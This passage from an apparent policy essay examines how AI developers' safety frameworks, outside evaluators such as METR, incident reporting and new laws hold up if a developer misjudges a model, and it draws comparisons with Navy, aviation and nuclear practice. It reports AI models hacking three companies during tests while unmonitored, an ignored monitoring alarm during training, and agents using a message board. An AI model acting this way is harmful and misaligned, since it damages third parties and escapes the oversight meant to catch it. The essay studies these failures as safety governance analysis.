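Distrust can also make companies less open. If inspectors treat every admission as an offence, companies will soon admit very little. Branscomb wrote that threats of tough, centralised regulation are unlikely to make firms want to cooperate, and that executives complained privately about a profound lack of trust between government and industry. At GM, staff avoided writing things down because they thought the lawyers did not want a record.

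The Navy's submarine programme partly avoids this problem because its auditors look for faults rather than someone to blame. When openness depends on goodwill, investigators such as METR also have to worry about discouraging companies from inviting them in. A legal duty to share information would make investigators less dependent on the company's permission, though staff who feared punishment might still share as little as possible.

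Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described another drawback in *Going by the Book* (1982), a study of American regulators. Inspectors who apply every rule literally force companies to correct harmless violations, while dangers that no rule covers go unnoticed. Managers come to resent the inspectors and do only what the rules require. A rule strict enough for the worst company will also create unnecessary work for the best ones.

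The Navy keeps its strictest rules for flooding and surfacing, so people can see what each rule is for. This approach would only partly work for AI, because a test that reveals one model's main danger may be useless for the next. AI developers probably need a few firm limits on outcomes nobody could accept, and more freedom in how they stay within those limits.

The last worry is that a company that expects others to police it may stop policing itself. If a regulator approves a product, its maker may take this as proof of safety and stop looking for problems, much as Ford's recall group did when the Pinto met Ford's own standard. The regulator can reduce this risk by making the company show first that the product is safe, then checking only a sample of its evidence without saying in advance which part. Outside checks do not seem to make companies careless in general, since injuries fell at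 the California workplaces that inspectors visited at random. But those were small firms with common hazards, so the worry may be more justified for a large company with a rare hazard.

### Learning by releasing

OpenAI has a third approach, which it calls iterative deployment, that expects errors and relies on learning from them. The company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when it finds them.

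There is a good argument for this. No test can anticipate everything hundreds of millions of people will do with a chatbot, and it is better to find a fault in a weak model than in a strong one. The flattering GPT-4o update, for example, prompted OpenAI to promise tests for sycophancy. An approach that allowed no mistakes would have kept ChatGPT off the market, and many of its faults would have gone unnoticed. But OpenAI could have learned about sycophancy without its users, because Anthropic already had a test for it.

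David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for three and a half years, resigned in autumn 2026 because he thought this approach had become too dangerous. He had helped draft the company's frontier safety framework, which sets out the safeguards that different model capabilities require, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he explained his decision in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

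Robinson's central claim is that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable", as Bot Mutiny quotes him. He blames OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next, which he thinks leaves too little time for care, rather than bad people. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices".

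新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article that retells the essay at length, adds that Robinson could not remember a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. In its account, he wanted AI laboratories to work more like nuclear plants, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person pressing the wrong button could not cause a catastrophe. He thought that before building much stronger systems, researchers should find ways to ensure that models choose safely even when nobody is watching. He believed the pressure to do all this would have to come from outside the company.

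The same article describes another failure, which happened after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response to the Hugging Face breach. Monitoring software raised an alarm about a model in training, but the run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. The rule OpenAI announced in August allows about an hour. If the account is accurate, OpenAI had learned from the breach to watch its models more closely but could not yet count on a quick response.

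An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," the spokesperson said, according to Reuters. OpenAI had paused some training after the breach. But this safeguard works only if the company recognises when it needs to slow down, which Robinson doubts.

Robinson's experience is strong evidence that the work was hurried, but weaker evidence about how to fix it. Boeing had plenty of people who knew how to keep aircraft safe, and it still put MCAS on the 737 MAX. Aviation and nuclear power also learned much of what they know about safety from accidents, and the Navy wrote its submarine safety rules only after losing the Thresher. These industries survived trial and error because even their worst errors left people able to investigate and improve the next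 design.

### When an error costs too much

A company can therefore learn from an error only if people notice it soon, the harm is small enough to bear, someone can stop it, and the lesson still applies to the next product. GPT-4o's April update met all four conditions fairly well. People did not notice the milder flattery of the March version soon enough. The Hugging Face breach was harder to stop because OpenAI did not know it was happening.

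The breach also shows a limit of learning from deployment, because it happened during a test. A cautious launch cannot prevent any serious harm that a model might cause before release.

Trial and error works poorly for rare disasters. Thirty releases without a disaster cannot rule out a 5% risk per release, so a developer that waits for evidence may get none until the first disaster. Some disasters would also leave no chance to try again. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, has warned of a serious risk that AI could cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, according to 新智元. Others think this is much less likely, but if it is possible at all, nobody can plan to learn from it afterwards.

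Some of the people who replied to Kendiukhov hoped for a near miss that does severe damage and frightens companies into being more careful. The Navy became more careful after it lost the submarine Thresher, though it did not always keep to its new rules. This plan depends on the first serious accident being large enough to change people's behaviour but small enough to survive, and no one can control how large it is.

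A company could sort its possible errors into two kinds in advance. It could keep learning from awkward answers, poor advice on minor matters and other faults that it can find and reverse quickly. It would need to show before a test or release that its safeguards work against break-ins, help with weapons and anything that could spread beyond its control, even if its own analysis is wrong. The company may sort an error wrongly, as OpenAI did when it treated its agents' message board as an ordinary quirk of training. A developer that is unsure can treat an error as the more serious kind until it has evidence otherwise. It will then delay some harmless products, while its rivals may not delay theirs.

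## How AI developers' risk management holds up if the developer is mistaken

In their published frontier safety frameworks, the leading AI developers have promised to take precautions before they go ahead with dangerous models. A framework might say that once a model can help a science graduate make a chemical weapon, the developer will block requests for that help and protect the model from theft. But the developer writes the framework, runs most of the tests and decides whether it has met its own conditions.

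If the developer has misjudged a model, the outcome depends on who can stop a release or a test, what happens when nobody decides, who the safety staff report to, who produces the evidence, how people outside the company learn of incidents, and how much harm one error can do.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

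Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's argument for continuing makes sense if it is more careful than its rivals and they would carry on without it. A company that is sincerely wrong about either will keep going when it should stop, and several companies could reason this way at once. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also allow for what competitors do. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, so its firmest commitment to wait applies only when it is well ahead.

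Anthropic's old promise gave less protection against mistakes than it seemed to, because it took effect only after the company recognised that a model had become dangerous. Its new policy requires a public risk report every three to six months, which gives outsiders more chances to notice an error. The policy also requires a published list of safety goals, but Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments".

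### Who can stop a release

Giving several people the right to stop a release helps when somebody has seen a danger that the person in charge has underrated. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The decision needs approval from the board and the Trust only when it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already creating much of the risk.

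The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, after advice from a group of senior staff. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to the company's own governance bodies.

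None of these arrangements helps much if the leaders sincerely believe that a model is safe and the board hears only from them. At Anthropic, both the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the officer, Sam McCandlish, have to be satisfied, which is better than relying on one person. But both co-founded the company, so they may well share the same assumptions. By contrast, the Navy's submarine programme lets any of three groups, each with a different job, stop a certification.

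### What happens when nobody decides

A default matters when people are unsure or slow, as at GM, where managers kept postponing the vote on a recall. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches a listed danger level cannot launch until the governance body has accepted the case for its safety, so indecision delays the launch. Similarly, OpenAI's rule requires training and tests to pause unless staff can clear an alert.

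Anthropic's default is weaker for models that only its own staff use. Once it determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy does not require staff to stop using the model in the meantime.

All these rules depend on someone first noticing a sign of danger, so nothing triggers the default when leaders are confident and wrong. An approval that expired would be more useful. If permission to run a model lapsed every three months unless someone showed that its safeguards still worked, the company would have to recheck them even when nobody was worried.

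Such a rule might have caught a fault at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. The company changed its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons as a result. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, said he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would choose to reveal them all.

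### Whom safety staff answer to

A worried employee needs to be able to reach someone other than the manager who wants to proceed. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed that AI developers adopt a scheme used in banking and other industries. The first line is the research and product teams, who build the model and are responsible for managing its risks day to day. The second is risk and compliance specialists, who set standards, advise those teams and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

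Suppose a product team tests a chatbot for dangerous advice. A risk specialist might object that the team tested it only in English. An internal auditor would check whether anyone was required to answer that objection before launch, and would tell the directors if no one was. Schuett thought the scheme could reveal gaps that each team assumed another was covering, and could help directors supervise managers.

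In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett wrote that whistleblowers could take their concerns to internal auditors. He also named three drawbacks: auditing slows work down, senior managers can win the auditors over, and the auditors may not be skilled enough to recognise a bad practice.

The important feature is that auditors report to the board. At Silicon Valley Bank, an auditor could have told the directors that the bank had changed the assumptions behind its risk staff's warning. This would help if a leader was sincerely wrong but someone lower down was right. It would do little if the whole company shared the mistake, because auditors mostly check whether people followed a sound process.

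Anthropic has parts of the scheme. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one possible recipient is an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. Complaints about the officer also go to a board member. The board gets an update every quarter. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions. Anthropic's governance rules mention an internal review but no audit department that reports to the board. At OpenAI, senior staff review dangerous capabilities and advise the company's leaders, who make the decision. Google DeepMind's reviewers also work inside the company whose models they assess.

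### Who produces the evidence

An outside team can catch a mistake that everyone inside a company shares, if the team does more than read the company's conclusions. Anthropic's work with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, is the best documented example.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR found the survey too small and too vague, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its argument was inadequate and might not work for the next model.

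Anthropic's policy treats it as a serious warning if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate and AI's own contribution to research is plausibly a large part of the reason. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

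In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

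Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if the company determines that it is. Anthropic could have written this rule in good faith, but the rule doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. If the evidence gives a 40% chance that the threshold has been crossed, a company that goes by its best estimate will carry on as before. A more cautious rule would treat the threshold as crossed until the company could rule it out, though this would lead to some unnecessary precautions.

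Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On 10 November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, though Anthropic may have been about to say so anyway.

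Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past this threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own officers, board or Trust decide whether both conditions apply. If they wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic would not have to get the review. The Trust can, however, ask for one at any time.

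### What METR could see and publish

METR had far more access for its November review than outside evaluators normally get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

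Brinsa notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

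Anthropic's control over what METR published varied from one project to the next.

| METR's work | What METR used | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the section on misaligned models, 20 October | The private risk report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Review and assessment of research speed, 5 November | The private report, internal data and interviews | Could redact anything not already public |
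| Test of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, published 9 November | Access to the model and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit METR's draft |

The terms in the first row come from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The terms in the last row come from METR (2026), which approved the final wording.

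METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR was allowed to say where a redaction mattered, and it admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

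Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could add to the danger that METR was assessing. But outsiders cannot tell whether each redaction was necessary. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions and suggested that Congress should obtain the full report. A government body with secure access could check the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors.

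METR's review worked as an outside check should, finding that a public statement was more reassuring than the evidence justified and correcting it within three months. But METR could not delay anything, and Anthropic had invited it in.

The arrangement is also becoming more permanent. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. METR can afford to work unpaid because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still needs the companies to give it access.

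Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat supports that view.

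Independent testers can still miss a developer's mistakes if their tests are poor. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) describes doubts about both the science and the independence of evaluations as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their use of outside testers. If the developer and the outside team use the same flawed benchmark, they will make the same mistake.

### How incidents leave the company

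Reporting an incident can help stop other companies from repeating the mistake, though it cannot prevent the first failure. It also brings in people who do not share the company's view of what went wrong. OpenAI has a voluntary disclosure process. Anthropic's policy requires the company to tell its board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a serious safety risk, but says only that it "may" tell the public. State and European laws now require all three developers to make some reports to governments.

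*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It finds that systems usually aim either to help people learn or to hold companies responsible, because the two aims call for different rules. A pilot who expects a fine is unlikely to volunteer a mistake. Aviation therefore has several systems. The FAA regulates airlines, but pilots and others can report errors and near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

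Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of sources. Information about pesticide poisoning in the United States comes from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison centres, among others. Having varied sources matters most when a developer is sincerely wrong, because a company cannot report an incident it has not recognised. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had been able to report what they saw in July to the same office, someone there might have connected the two reports sooner.

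In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called for an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents. The usual model for such an agency is the NTSB, which investigated Boeing's door plug failure but cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Wei and Heim think that lacking these powers makes companies more willing to cooperate, partly because cooperating gives them access to what investigators learn.

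The NTSB can also compel companies to produce records, a power that METR and Redwood lacked at OpenAI. An investigative body with the NTSB's powers could have asked the on-call staff why they advised continuing the test. It would need people who understand AI systems well, but such people are scarce and often work for the companies under investigation.

### How much harm one error can do

Limiting what a model can reach, for example by testing it on a machine with no internet connection, is the best protection against a leader who is confident but wrong.

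All three developers plan to tighten security as models become more capable. Anthropic also aims to keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development work, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". OpenAI has added barriers between its test environments and the internet. Google DeepMind's framework recommends stronger protection against theft at higher danger levels. Protection against theft is important because a developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own service but cannot recall a stolen copy.

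Developers have tended to remove protections in the tests where they matter most. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan of GovAI said models inside the laboratories had often lacked safeguards. This was true at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions.

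Developers have a good reason to remove a model's refusals when testing whether it can hack, because the test is useless if the model refuses to try. But this doesn't justify removing other safeguards. The developer can still keep the machine isolated, monitor what the model does and set an automatic time limit. Each of these safeguards would work even if the people running the test thought the test was harmless, as long as they could not turn the safeguard off for convenience.

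### What the law adds

Until recently, nearly all of these arrangements were voluntary. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws make it harder for a developer to abandon its framework quietly, but the developer still decides much of what the framework contains.

| Law or arrangement | When it applies | Main duties | What the developer still judges |
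|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Related duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Assess severe risks, use outside evaluators in most cases, report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | How much risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | Danger thresholds and safeguards |
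| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Much of the framework's content |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Much of the framework that auditors will examine |
| US pre-release access | Since June 2026 | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release | Formally, whether to take part |

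The EU code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it promises to proceed only if it considers the risks acceptable by criteria it sets itself. The company also promises to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and auditing severe risks, an arrangement close to Schuett's three lines.

California can penalise a developer that breaks its own published framework. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This exception is fair to an honest company, but it leaves the rule doing little to prevent honest mistakes.

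Illinois comes closest to requiring an independent check. The law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state to require annual outside audits of large AI developers. If auditors only compare what a company did with its own framework, they could approve a developer that carefully followed a bad framework. An annual audit may also come too late for a model released the month after the previous audit.

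The federal arrangement has fewer published rules but may have more force. The June 2026 executive order says it creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July. Lawfare, a legal publication, described the result as a licensing system in practice. The government's power to block a model is a real safeguard against a mistaken developer, but outsiders cannot judge how good that safeguard is because the administration has refused to release information about its testing.

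Courts offer another check on developers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could be liable for omitting a cheap safeguard even if its rivals omitted it too. But a court can act only after harm has occurred, and the damage might be more than the company could pay for.

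### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. He would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

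Several of these measures would work even if a developer's leaders were wrong. The power to block training would belong to someone outside the company. The waiting period would make delay the default, and it is about as long as METR's eleven-week assessment. It would also cover models that only employees use, which a check before public release can miss. Brinsa points out that such a model may be helping to build its successor before outsiders know it exists.

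David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means regulation that serves the industry it is meant to control. An established company can benefit from expensive rules if smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them, and few rivals could match Anthropic's planned spending on evaluators. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. They may have done so because they share his fears, or because all three companies would benefit from keeping newcomers out.

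The charge is a reason to look closely at the details, not proof that the measures would fail. A law could exempt small developers, as New York's does by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's policy also says that small developers should be spared unnecessary work. The risk of capture would be greater if the leading companies wrote the tests, chose the evaluators or supplied most of the regulator's staff. Boeing's certification of its own aircraft on the FAA's behalf shows what can happen when a regulator depends too much on the company it supervises.

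### A model that the tests wrongly cleared

Suppose a developer gives a new model 50 hacking tasks. The developer's framework calls for strict safeguards if the model solves 20 of them, and the model solves eight. But the testers stopped every attempt after an hour, and the model would have solved 30 with a full day for each task. Nobody at the company realises this, so they all sincerely believe that the model is well below the danger level.

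The chief executive and the head of safety can each stop the release, but they see a score of eight and approve it. A board that received the same report would do the same. A rule to pause after an alert doesn't help either, because there has been no alert. The developer would delay the release only if its rules required evidence that the test had measured the best the model could do.

One tester wonders whether the time limit is too short, but her manager thinks an hour is plenty. If she can go to an internal auditor, the auditor can ask who chose the limit and whether anyone had tried a longer one, even without knowing anything about hacking. If no employee has doubts, the auditor will find the problem only if they happen to examine that test.

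An outside team that reruns the developer's test will also get eight. A team that designs its own tasks and allows a day for each has a good chance of finding the error, given access to the model and enough time. Government testers could do the same in the 30 days before release. Under California's law, the developer could probably defend its statement that the model was safe, because it made the statement in good faith.

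If every check fails, the harm depends on how the developer releases the model. A release to 100 million users would reach about 1,000 attackers if one user in 100,000 would use the model for a serious attack. At the same rate, a release to 10,000 users would have a one-in-ten chance of reaching even one attacker, and a lower chance if the developer had checked who the users were. With the smaller release, the developer could hear from the first victim while it still had few customers to cut off, and other developers could check whether they had set the same time limit.
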